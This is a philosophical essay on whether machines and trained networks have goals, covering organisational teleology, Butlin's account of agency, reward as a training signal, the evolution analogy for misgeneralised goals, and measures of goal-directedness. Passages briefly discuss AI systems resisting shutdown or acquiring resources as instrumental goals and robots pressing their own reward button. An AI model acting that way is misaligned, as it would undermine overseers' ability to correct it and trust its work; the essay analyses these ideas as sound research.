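If anything that keeps itself in existence by its own activity has ends, then many lifeless things have them. A candle flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, turns wax into vapour, and creates a draught that draws in oxygen and carries away waste. A hurricane also sustains itself. Mossio and colleagues accept these examples. They also say that we can explain a flame's burning partly by its effects, and that a flame has closure. They deny only that its parts have functions, because all its ingredients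 combine to produce a single pattern that contributes to its own maintenance in a single way.

A flame is probably not so simple. It melts a small pool of wax around the wick, and the pool feeds the flame. The pool has a definite place, the flame made it, and it contributes something that the draught does not, so it seems to meet all three conditions for having a function. One could describe the candle less finely, so that the pool no longer counted as a separate part, but then the pool's function would depend on the observer's description, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

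Later versions add requirements that exclude flames. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, say that a system must constrain itself and that a circular process is not enough. *Life as Plasmas* treats closure as what separates a cell from a flame, although Mossio and colleagues had accepted that both have closure. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, thinks the emphasis on self-production was too narrow. Living systems also keep themselves alive by controlling their internal processes and how they behave.

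Flames' lack of control is a better reason to exclude them than their number of parts. Many bacteria start making enzymes to digest another sugar when their preferred one runs out, whereas a flame that runs out of wax goes out. But using control as the criterion makes the boundary less sharp, because control comes in degrees and many machines have some. For example, a computer that slows its processor when it gets too hot is regulating itself in a way that protects it.

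### Ends that people set

Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, uses the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic ends to argue that organisms are not machines. He grants that both use energy and have parts that work together towards an end. But a machine serves its maker or user, while an organism acts on its own behalf. So a whole machine has a function, whereas only the parts of an organism do. In an example he quotes from McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant. The pump in an air conditioner helps the air conditioner to work, but this is good for its owner and not for the air conditioner.

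If this is right, extrinsic ends depend on intrinsic ones, since a machine can serve somebody's ends only if somebody has ends. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues on similar grounds that philosophers should stop modeling organisms on artifacts. The purposes of artifacts presuppose agents, so they have to be explained in terms of agents.

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) applies Aristotle's version of the distinction to AI. An oak grows and reproduces by nature, but a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. A wooden bed can burn because it is made of wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie regards AI systems as very complex artifacts whose ends people impose through design, training and deployment. The hardware, the trained model and the service built on it may each have a different end, and these can conflict.

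An imposed end can still make certain means necessary. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. For example, a saw has to be made of something hard if it is to cut. Fourie uses the idea to explain instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or resisting shutdown, which researchers expect to be useful to advanced AI systems with many different final goals. A system cannot finish a task if someone switches it off halfway through. If it protected itself for this reason, it would look rather like an organism, but its survival would be a means to an end that people had set, whereas on the organisational view a tree's survival is the end itself.

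These authors differ over whether machines could have ends of their own. Kant says that the parts of an artifact can never produce one another, because only nature supplies the material. This does not follow, since a builder could assemble natural materials into something whose parts then produced one another. Nicholson describes organisms and machines as different kinds of system, but his main reason is that machines need somebody else to build, maintain and repair them, which is true of the machines we have but could change. Fourie holds that artifacts, as artifacts, lack ends of their own in principle, and that this is true even of AI systems that modify themselves, because they do so within limits that people impose.

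López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, agree that the function of a conventional artifact, such as a hammer or a thermostat, comes from its user or designer. But they treat having intrinsic ends as one of several marks of an organism, not enough by itself to distinguish every organism from every possible machine.

Anyone who thinks organisation matters rather than origin should share this caution. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch. Suppose a laboratory succeeded, and the cell went on to rebuild its membrane and replace its proteins like any other cell. It would meet every condition Mossio and colleagues lay down, and having been designed would not count against it. The same would be true of a robot that collected its own energy and raw materials and made all its own replacement parts.

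Today's machines are far from maintaining themselves in this way. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low, but it does not make its own parts. A trained network's parameters do not need such maintenance, because they stay the same on a disk with the power off. A dry seed can also stay almost inactive for years, but once it sprouts, it has to keep rebuilding itself or die, whereas a network that starts running again just uses the parameters it already has.

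### The sheepdog's end and the shepherd's

People can use almost anything for their own purposes. Kant mentions that people ride horses and use reindeer to pull sleighs, but he denies that such uses show what the animals are for. Nicholson similarly says that people who domesticate animals "hijack" the animals' activity and so give them functions they would not otherwise have.

An end that came from outside can govern behaviour from within, as it does more clearly in a sheepdog than in a reindeer in harness. Shepherds wanted their sheep in one place, so they bred from dogs that gathered sheep well, and a young collie may try to round up ducks or children before anyone has trained it. The shepherds' end now works through the dog's own inclinations, so that the dog circles the flock and changes course when a ewe breaks away.

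Herding could be said to serve the dog's own survival, because shepherds feed dogs that work. Mossio and colleagues would have difficulty objecting, since they allow that a nose may have the function of holding up glasses. But companies also pay for the electricity and repairs that keep a chatbot running because customers find its answers useful. If being fed for its work were enough to make herding the dog's own end, answering questions would be the chatbot's own end too. The difference is that the dog uses its food to maintain its own body, whereas technicians replace the chatbot's chips. Holt argues that extrinsic ends are also found in partnerships between species, not only in things that people use, though they are of a different sort from those of artifacts.

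Whose end it is should therefore be kept separate from whether the system pursues it. A watch serves its owner's end but does not pursue it, since it does nothing to catch up when it runs slow. A thermostat also serves its owner's end, and in a modest sense pursues it. The sheepdog pursues the shepherds' end much more flexibly, and most people would say the end is by now the dog's as well.

Trained machines can also behave as if they had ends that nobody set. The CoinRun network ran to the far right of the level, although its engineers wanted it to get the coin. Running there did nothing to maintain the network, so it was not an intrinsic end on the organisational account, but the engineers had not imposed it either. Fourie attributes behaviour that does not follow from an imposed end to chance-like combinations of training, users and circumstances. It may have been a coincidence that the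 coin always lay on the right in training, but the network went there regularly afterwards, and Aristotle denied that regular results are due to chance. Whether running right was the network's goal depends on how its behaviour was controlled, not on whether it maintains itself.

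## What turns a function into a goal

A heart has a function but no goal, whereas a dog searching the grass for a stick has a goal. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought learning makes the difference. In his view, an action is behaviour governed by thought, and an animal's thoughts come to govern its behaviour only through learning.

### The bird and the panda

Suppose a bird pecks at various things around it and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system already goes into a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. Because pecking in that state brings food, a connection forms between the state and the pecking, and the bird comes to eat red pellets selectively. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the three conditions that make this pecking an action for Dretske:

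1. some internal state of the bird is correlated with red pellets,
2. the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, and
3. it learns this partly because of the correlation.

The third condition matters most because it makes what the state indicates part of the reason the bird pecks. Dretske was willing to say that the bird thinks there is a red pellet in front of it and pecks because of what it thinks.

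Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. One answer is that without this requirement a thermostat would be an agent, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer too simple but accepts the requirement. He suggests that an agent may need some independence from what its designers knew.

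His own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts pictures into a thousand categories. In training, it receives a picture and assigns each category a probability, then gradient descent adjusts its parameters to bring the answer closer to the correct label. Eventually some pattern of activation correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects the pattern to the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it does not seem to be pursuing anything and, like the heart, just does a job well or badly.

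Butlin proposes instead that something is an agent if and only if:

1. it responds selectively to at least some inputs, and does so because of a process that involves learning, and
2. this process is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and that it works to increase a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

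He intends this to be an account of goals too, since on his view all agents have goals and nothing else does.

AlexNet fails the second condition. Its answer has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training compares one answer with one label, so it cannot learn to give an answer for the sake of what follows. In a video game, by contrast, each button press changes what appears on the screen. Butlin's example is DQN, a network that learned Atari games from the pixels and the score. DQN receives only the change in the score and is not given the right move, and a move that leaves the score unchanged may be the only way to reach a place where it can win points.

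### Credit for a move that earns nothing

DQN uses a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. After each move it calculates an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward for the move, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The system then changes Q(s, a) by the error times a fraction called the learning rate.

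Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and every estimate starts at 0. A first move earns nothing but leads to a second move, which earns 10 and ends the run. On the first run, the error for the first move is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate stays at 0. The error for the second move is 10, so its estimate rises to 5. On the second run, the second move's estimate is now 5, so the error for the first move is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and its estimate rises to 2.25.

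The system could instead have started with a rival move that earns 1 immediately and ends the run. The table shows the estimates after each of the first four runs, along with the rival move's estimate after the same number of tries.

| Runs | First move | Second move | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 | 0.94 |

The rival's estimate can approach 1 but never exceed it, so the first move is ahead for good after two runs. The first move's estimate approaches 9, which is 10 times the discount factor. With a discount factor below 0.1, the rival would end up with the higher estimate.

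The system also has to try the first move more than once. If it tried the rival move first and then always chose the move with the highest estimate, it would never discover the 10, because 0.5 is more than 0. Systems like DQN therefore choose some moves at random.

The first move is never rewarded itself, so all of its value comes from what it makes possible. The system learns to make the move because of what it leads to, which is why Butlin treats reinforcement learning differently from the training of AlexNet.

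Other methods get the same result differently. R-Max builds a table of what each move leads to and another of the reward in each state, then calculates several moves ahead. Monte Carlo control plays many complete runs and averages the total reward that followed each move. It never records which state a move led to, but Butlin counts it as sensitive to instrumental value because those states affect the totals. He excludes systems that solve bandit problems, which resemble a gambler's choice among slot machines. Such a system learns which option gives the most reward, but its choice does not change the situation it faces next.

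This exclusion makes Dretske's bird a borderline case. If pellets keep appearing whatever the bird does, choosing what to peck at is much like choosing a slot machine. Butlin could reply that eating a pellet takes at least two steps, picking it up and then swallowing it, and that birds can learn much longer sequences. That is probably enough to make the bird an agent, but it would be odd if its pecking stopped being an action whenever food came in a single step.

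### A copy, a frozen player and a planner

If someone records the moves a trained player makes in every state, supervised learning can train a second network to make the same moves. Butlin says only the original player is an agent, even if the two behave identically. The original makes its moves because its learning was sensitive to what they led to. The copy learned only to match a list of correct answers, as AlexNet did.

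Real systems come close to this case. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter language model whose first stage of training was supervised learning on records of long tasks, including web searches, scientific research and engineering. The records the model's developers generated averaged 45,000 tokens. This stage was meant to give the model broad abilities on long tasks. On Butlin's account, a model that had got those abilities only by copying would not yet be an agent.

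This verdict is hard to reconcile with the theory of functions that Butlin builds on. A young beetle's green colour has the function of hiding the beetle because the colour is a copy of colours that hid earlier beetles. The second network's moves are likewise copies of moves that the first network kept because of what they led to. Butlin says this history explains the second network's moves only through the origin of its training data, but the success of earlier beetles also explains the young beetle's colour only through the origin of its genes. If functions can pass to copies, we need a further reason to think goals cannot.

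Butlin's view of frozen systems is more natural. Engineers often stop training a player once it is good enough, and from then on it cannot learn. He holds that it is still an agent, since its moves still result from the right kind of learning. It became an agent gradually, as learning came to explain more of what it did. If only systems that can still learn were agents, the player would lose its goal the moment training stopped, even though it would play the same way as before. A drawback of Butlin's view is that a frozen player and a perfect copy of it differ in whether they have goals, though they are internally identical. He accepts this, just as he accepts that Davidson's Swampman would not at first be an agent.

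The third test case is a planner that never learned. Its programmers give it an accurate map and a destination, and it compares possible routes and picks the best. Butlin denies that it is an agent because it has so little independence from its programmers. Räz (2016) also argues, in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, that an agent must have learned, because agency presupposes control and control is acquired by learning. But a planner with a good map seems to have control over its route from the start. It also chooses each turn for what that turn makes possible later, more obviously than a player trained by Monte Carlo control, which need not represent where its moves lead.

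The word "goal" therefore has two senses. In the historical sense, a goal is the outcome for which past learning selected a behaviour, and it is the standard by which that behaviour now succeeds or fails. In the causal sense, a goal is something now in the system that represents an outcome and steers the system towards it. A frozen player trained by Monte Carlo control has a goal in the historical sense, but may have nothing inside it that represents the outcome. The planner has a goal in the causal sense, even if somebody typed in the destination a minute ago. A system using R-Max has a goal in both senses.

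Butlin objects that an account based on present causes could not separate AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. The objection is fair if the present cause has to be reasoning. DQN compares numbers before each move, but AlexNet compares numbers too, and DQN's numbers are estimates of future reward only because of how it learned them. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin allows for several forms of agency. Reinforcement learners can satisfy the conditions for a minimal form, while those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something he thinks we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

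### Language models that act over many steps

In 2022 Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict text are not agents. During training, such a model receives a passage, predicts the next word, and learns from the word that actually came next. Its predictions do not affect which passages it receives later. When people later use the model to write paragraphs, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but the model never learned to exploit this. Butlin adds that even a model that looked ahead at possible continuations would not be an agent if it did so only to predict the next word better.

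He noted that some companies also trained their models by reinforcement learning on human ratings, but did not say whether this made them agents. That depends on what counts as one output. If an output is a whole reply, the model produces it, receives a score and moves on to an unrelated question, which looks like a bandit problem. If an output is a single word, each word affects what the model can write next, and the score depends on the whole sequence. The training would then seem to meet Butlin's second condition.

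The ambiguity mostly disappears when a model works on a task over many steps and its surroundings respond to what it does. *T1* (2026), by researchers at Tencent and several universities, describes a model with 122 billion parameters that types commands into a real computer system. It can use its tools more than 300 times on one task. Its training rewards it according to how many of the task's automatic checks its work passes. The developers' training raised its success rate on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks from 43.8 to 64.0 per cent.

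Such a model meets both of Butlin's conditions. Installing a missing program may not pass any checks, but it lets later commands work. Training can reinforce the installation because of what it led to, as in the example of the move that earns nothing. In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) go further by rewarding each step for progress on the task. They built 1,170 training tasks with measures of progress, because a single reward at the end of a long task gives a model little to learn from. A step that makes progress is rewarded immediately, so its credit depends less on later steps. But a step like reading a file may make no measurable progress, so its value still lies in what it makes possible.

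The evidence about the leading companies is less direct. Chris Barber and JS Denain write in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI that reinforcement learning environments, settings in which a model can act and receive a score, have become central to how these companies train their models. They cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on environments over the following year. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. They attribute 18 months of gains to reinforcement learning and other training done after the base model had learned to predict text.

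These sources are enough to make Butlin's old verdict a poor guide to leading models, though they don't show how much of a given model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. His account also implies that one model can be an agent in producing some outputs but not others, because he judges each output by its causes. For example, a model may be acting for a goal it acquired through reinforcement learning when it repairs a program, but only doing what it learned from predicting text when it continues a nursery rhyme.

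Some readers will think that this makes agency too easy to acquire. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* warns against treating networks as agents just because the field habitually calls them that. A network's behaviour often affects its later training data, but the paper does not regard this as strong evidence that the network is an agent. It gives more weight to the evidence that humans and other animals learn in a similar way. Butlin can accept the warning because he describes only a minimal form of agency. His conditions show that training can give a language model a goal in the historical sense, but they do not show what the model represents when it acts.

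### Whether the goal is the reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a system's goal need not be reward just because reinforcement learning adjusts the system to earn more of it. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A robot that picks up rubbish would be a reward optimiser if it would rather press its own reward button than put any rubbish away.

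Turner thinks people misunderstand reward, which he says "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He thinks we should see it as a way of building dispositions, not as a description of what the agent is meant to want. Suppose the robot puts a can in the bin and its trainer presses the button. The training procedure then strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising a can and reaching for it. If the robot was not thinking about reward at the time, the procedure has no thoughts about reward to strengthen.

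The mechanics of training support part of this. Butlin points out in his slides for *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that in a simple network the reward changes the parameters only after the network has processed an input, so it makes no difference to how the network processes that input. The reward for a move therefore cannot be a cause of that move, though something in the network might represent the reward to come.

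Textbooks contain proofs that certain reinforcement learning methods arrive at the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that the conditions of these proofs do not hold in the real world. If they did, he says, a person's own learning could force them to become a drug addict, because drugs are highly rewarding even if they are on the other side of the world. But people can decline to try drugs, and a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. In the small Q-learning example, too, the system never learns the value of the first move unless it tries it.

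Another argument for reward as the goal is that training selects systems that earn a lot of reward. Turner replies that it equally selects whatever goes along with reward. If the robot earns reward exactly when it reaches the only red object in the room, training favours reaching that object and reaching red things as much as earning reward. In Sober's terms, this is partly selection *of* systems that reach red things, not selection *for* reaching them. But Turner's conclusion still holds, because a system may respond to something that merely accompanied success, as the CoinRun network did.

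The argument has limits, some of which Turner acknowledges. He mainly discusses methods that adjust behaviour directly. DQN instead chooses its moves by comparing estimates of future reward, so those estimates do guide its behaviour. Turner also wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on a lot of text about reward, so it could produce reasoning about reward that reinforcement learning then strengthens. Turner has since conceded this, though he still does not expect ordinary training to produce reward optimisers.

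*Two notions of a goal* proposes a compromise. It distinguishes target states, which an agent's actions aim to bring about, from a success metric, a quantity the agent uses to represent how valuable a state is. A person's target state might be eating an ice cream, and the metric might be a value that the brain's reward signals convey. The essay agrees with Turner that agents do not usually learn to pursue reward as such. But an animal that keeps learning all its life has to decide when to try a new food instead of a familiar one, and the essay argues that we cannot explain this decision without a common measure of value that the animal is trying to increase.

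This is a good point about animals and any machine that keeps learning while in use, but it applies less to a system that engineers have frozen. According to the essay itself, a frozen system only pursues the target states it has already learned. Past rewards explain how it came to pursue them, but it can keep pursuing them without further rewards.

### Contraception

People who worry about the goals of trained machines often compare the machines with humans. Biologists measure evolutionary success by inclusive genetic fitness, which counts how much a gene is passed on through its bearer's own offspring and through help to relatives who share it. Natural selection favoured our ancestors' traits because they raised this fitness, yet people use contraception. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an early statement of the comparison, observes that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness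 before the twentieth century, and that people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms.

According to *Two notions of a goal*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew the general lesson in 2019 that a search for things that do well by one measure can produce something that itself searches for things that do well by another. Natural selection, for example, favoured reproduction and produced people, who make plans for the sake of love, comfort or amusement.

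1. Natural selection shaped human beings by their reproductive success.
2. Human beings do not generally have reproductive success as their goal, and in new circumstances they often act against it.
3. So selecting things by a measure does not guarantee that they will pursue it.
4. So a machine trained to score well by a measure may pursue something else, and this may become apparent only in new circumstances.

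*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* supports the second step with a thought experiment. Someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to make a being that will spread your genes as effectively as possible. A person whose only goal was genetic fitness would gladly accept, but most people would be horrified.

Some critics reply that people have not abandoned what selection favoured. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence enormously increased our success by evolution's own measure. If intelligent species often stopped reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by earlier species that died out. The researcher Katja Grace suggests that natural selection in the broadest sense favours whatever continues to exist, not only genes. People do not have as many children as they could, but humanity may last a very long time and spread to other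 stars, so she thinks we are doing surprisingly well by that standard.

These replies are about what happens to people, but the question was what people pursue. Almost anyone with plans has a reason to stay alive, whatever the plans are, so humanity's survival would not show that survival is people's ultimate goal. Grace's standard is also very different from the one biologists use. A trait can spread because its bearers do better than their neighbours, even if the whole population suffers. For example, a trunk lets the first tree among bushes take their light, but a wood full of trees may produce less fruit than the bushes did.

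*The evolution argument sucks* makes a more careful case that people partly want what selection favoured. Selection favours leaving descendants who share one's traits, not making as many copies of a molecule as possible. Animals could easily put extra copies of their DNA in every cell, but this would not help their traits to spread. And most people do want there to be future people who resemble them. That is true, but this wish is much weaker than a desire to maximise one's descendants, and many people who have it still choose to have two children when they could have had six.

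*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) disputes the comparison between natural selection and machine training. Natural selection acts on genes, which influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but it doesn't directly adjust a person's desires. Each brain then learns for a lifetime, and nearly everything it learns is lost at death unless passed on through culture. Pope calculates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in twenty years, at a conservative rate of two a second, while natural selection makes one. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the network whose behaviour matters.

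Pope also compares ancestral and modern humans to two training runs of the same system on different data, rather than to one machine trained in one setting and then used in another. People today grew up in modern surroundings and learned their desires there. Different behaviour from two such runs would be unsurprising, and it tells us little about how one trained network will behave when its surroundings change.

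This is the best objection to treating contraception as evidence about machines. Because of it, we should be wary of inferring from the large gap between human desires and fitness that trained systems will have an equally large one. It does not refute the more modest conclusion that what a process selects for can differ from what its products pursue. *The evolution argument sucks* accepts that conclusion and says evolution can establish little more. One reader's reply to the essay states the general point without mentioning evolution. If a system with very many adjustable parts achieves a low error, we cannot tell from the low error how the system works, so we cannot safely infer what it will do in unfamiliar circumstances. CoinRun is direct evidence of this, since the same network played both the training levels and the new ones.

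Other critics want to replace the comparison. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that people who train machines choose both the surroundings and the rewards, much as people chose which dogs to breed. Boudry and Friederich also favour this comparison. The essay adds that dogs' genes do not encode a concept of what humans want from an ideal companion, and breeding could hardly put one there, whereas a language model can learn such a concept in training. Further training might then connect the concept to the model's behaviour, though the essay admits that having the concept does not guarantee this. The essay also claims that trainers have complete control over the reward, but this is limited reassurance because the CoinRun engineers had complete control over theirs.

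Learning in a single human life may be the closest comparison to machine training, since both are forms of learning. The breeding essay and *Two notions of a goal* both discuss it. A child learns to love dogs partly because playing with them is rewarding, and may then love dogs for their own sake. Turner thinks most people would decline to have their brain's reward system stimulated forever because they would lose the things they have come to care about. But he grants that some people value reward itself, and drug addiction suggests that reward can become very important to them. So the comparison does not settle what machines will pursue.

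### Failing by one standard and succeeding by another

Much of the disagreement about contraception comes from assuming that a standard set by past selection must also be a present cause. Sexual desire spread partly because it led to children, so producing children is one of its functions. A couple who use contraception prevent the desire from performing that function, but they have not failed at anything they were trying to do. They are motivated by affection or pleasure, and may be avoiding pregnancy on purpose.

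On Butlin's account, natural selection gives functions to traits such as sexual desire, but a person acquires goals by learning within a lifetime. Reproductive success was therefore never the couple's goal, even in the historical sense, unless they came to want children. The case shows a difference between the function of a desire and the goal of the person who has it, which is slightly different from a goal changing with circumstances.

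The CoinRun network is a clearer example of two goals diverging, because the same learning produced both. On Butlin's account, the network's history of reward sets the standard, so it fails when it runs past the coin. But if something inside the network steers it to the right, it succeeds at what it is now doing. An engineer can use the historical standard to judge whether the training worked. To predict what the network will do on a new level, she needs to know what is steering it, and several possibilities are consistent with its record of rewards.

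## Reading goals off behaviour without assuming a mind

People can often predict what a system will do without knowing what steers it or how it came to be that way. Someone who plays against an unfamiliar chess program can expect it to move its queen out of danger, whether engineers wrote its rules by hand or training produced them. Daniel Dennett turned this everyday habit into a general policy of ascribing a goal to a system whenever doing so predicts its behaviour better than a description of its workings would. The policy applies in the same way to evolved, designed and trained systems.

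### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett distinguishes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, someone playing against a chess computer would measure its voltages and apply the laws of physics, but nobody could finish that calculation in time to make a move. From the design stance, she assumes that the program works as its makers intended. If she knows that it begins with one of ten stored openings, she can predict its first moves without any physics. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and only has to work out what a sensible player with those beliefs and goals would do. In Dennett's illustration, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) retell it in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, she says that the program "wants" to protect its queen or "believes" that a bishop is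 under threat.

The intentional stance fails if a bug makes the program resign when it is winning, but someone who has read the code can still predict the resignation from the design stance. If the computer overheats, only the physical stance helps.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that ascribing goals and beliefs to a system has to explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. This is the usual reply to the objection that the policy seems too generous, since it could let us say that a thermometer wants to show the right temperature and believes that the room is at twenty degrees. Anyone who knows that the liquid in a thermometer expands as it warms can already predict what the thermometer will do, so ascribing wants to it doesn't improve the explanation.

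### One behaviour, many goals

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give a mathematical version of part of this idea. They describe a system only by its behaviour, that is, by how likely it is to produce each output after any series of inputs. An observer then imagines an environment that receives the outputs and sends back the inputs. This environment also marks some moments as successes, though the system may never find out which. The environment and its success signal together form a "teleo-environment", which stands for both what the system believes about its surroundings and what it is trying to do. The observer may ascribe those beliefs and that goal if the system's behaviour is optimal there, meaning that for every other possible behaviour

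chance of at least one success with the actual behaviour ≥ chance of at least one success with the other behaviour.

The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, because a system may act sensibly on false beliefs.

Suppose a figure in a corridor can take one step, left or right, and always steps right. The table lists five goals and beliefs that an observer might ascribe to it.

| Goal | Belief | Chance of success if it goes left | Chance of success if it goes right |
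|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the coin | The coin is probably on the right | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Avoid the coin | The coin is probably on the left | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Touch the coin | The coin is on the left, but the controls are reversed | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | Anything | 0 | 1 |
| Something certain to happen | Anything | 1 | 1 |

Stepping right is optimal in every row, so the observer may ascribe any of the five. The first two goals are opposites, but both fit the same behaviour because they are paired with different beliefs.

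The fourth row is trivial, and every system that always responds in the same way to the same inputs has a row like it. The observer imagines an environment in which the system loses all chance of success as soon as it departs from its actual behaviour. A stone then has the goal of staying where it is. A figure that tosses a coin to choose its direction cannot be the only optimal one in any environment, because if tossing the coin is optimal, always going left and always going right must be equally good. But it still fits the last row, so every system fits some goal. McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of no-go theorem, because it means that nobody can identify agents merely by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for something. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper with the proofs, notes that a behaviour with a trivial goal may also fit much less trivial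 ones.

The ascribed beliefs also depend on the ascribed goal. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. Nine times in ten it succeeds at the first step and enters room X, and otherwise it fails and enters room Y. It cannot tell the rooms apart. Lever A brings success in X, and lever B brings success in Y. The choice of lever matters only in Y, because in X the system has already succeeded. Pulling B therefore makes at least one success certain, while pulling A leaves the chance at 90 per cent. An optimal system pulls B, behaving as if it were sure that it had not succeeded yet, although it probably has.

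McGregor and colleagues admit that they cannot yet rank the permissible ascriptions, even though hardly anyone would explain a real animal's behaviour by a belief that it must do exactly what it does or fail. They suspect that taking account of limited memory and thinking power might help them do so. Their account lacks the central part of Dennett's policy, the requirement that an ascription be justified by how well it predicts behaviour.

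### Scoring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn that requirement into a number. They consider a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To find out how far the goal of getting cheese predicts this, they need a model of how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave, and they do not want to assume that it is a perfect one. So for each rate of success they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, the modelled mouse goes towards the cheese with probability

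e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

where β measures how reliably it pursues the goal. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it almost always gets the cheese.

The value that best predicts the actual mouse is β = 0.69, which gives a probability of 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gave to the mouse's actual choices, minus the same average for pure guessing:

(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

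A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as strictly. Multiplying all the values by ten does not change the score. No system can score above 0 for an outcome it cannot affect.

If the observer does not know the goal, an algorithm can search for the one that best predicts the behaviour. This search could again produce trivial goals, since "do exactly this" predicts every fixed behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues avoid them by scoring goals about outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up, rather than about the actions themselves. For the same reason, they think that scoring a language model's goals in terms of the text it produces would reveal little. Another remedy would be to penalise complicated goals.

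Their experiments used a small grid with a target, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the moving figure towards the cliff. They scored a figure that moved optimally as they made the target larger. Its score for reaching the target fell, because more ways of moving would now reach it by accident. But the score stayed high when the algorithm searched for the best goal, because the figure always headed for the nearest part of the target, and a goal of reaching only that part predicted its path better. So the goal that best predicts a behaviour may be narrower than the one the experimenters rewarded.

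CoinRun shows another limit, since the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end of the level would score the same on the training levels. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend on circumstances in this way, and suggest that deliberately changing the surroundings might separate a system's true goals from those that merely happened to fit its behaviour.

The score also compares the predictions we get from assuming a goal with guessing, whereas Dennett's policy compares them with those of a mechanical description. A thermostat would get a high score for keeping a room at twenty degrees, but the rule "heat when the strip is cold" predicts the same behaviour. So a high score is good evidence that an outcome and a behaviour are connected, but it does not show that we need the intentional stance to predict the behaviour.

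### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, move a figure around a maze. The model received the whole maze as a grid of characters and chose one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes with a single route. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers generated 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each.

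On open floors, every step the model took lay on a shortest path to the goal square, as did 66.6 per cent of its steps in the densest mazes. The researchers also rotated, mirrored and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal, but none of these changes made a statistically significant difference. A habit of going right, like the CoinRun network's, would have failed under these changes, so the steps may well have depended on the goal square itself.

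When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken steps led towards it. When a grid had two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. "Reach the goal square" therefore predicts most of what the model does, but predictions that ignore keys will sometimes be wrong.

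The researchers also trained a probe to decode a map of the maze from the model's activations. On average, the probe placed the figure and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of the model's steps were optimal on this decoded map. Of the steps that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9 per cent would have been right on the decoded map. A mistaken step may therefore still be aimed at the goal, as when someone takes a wrong turn after misreading a map.

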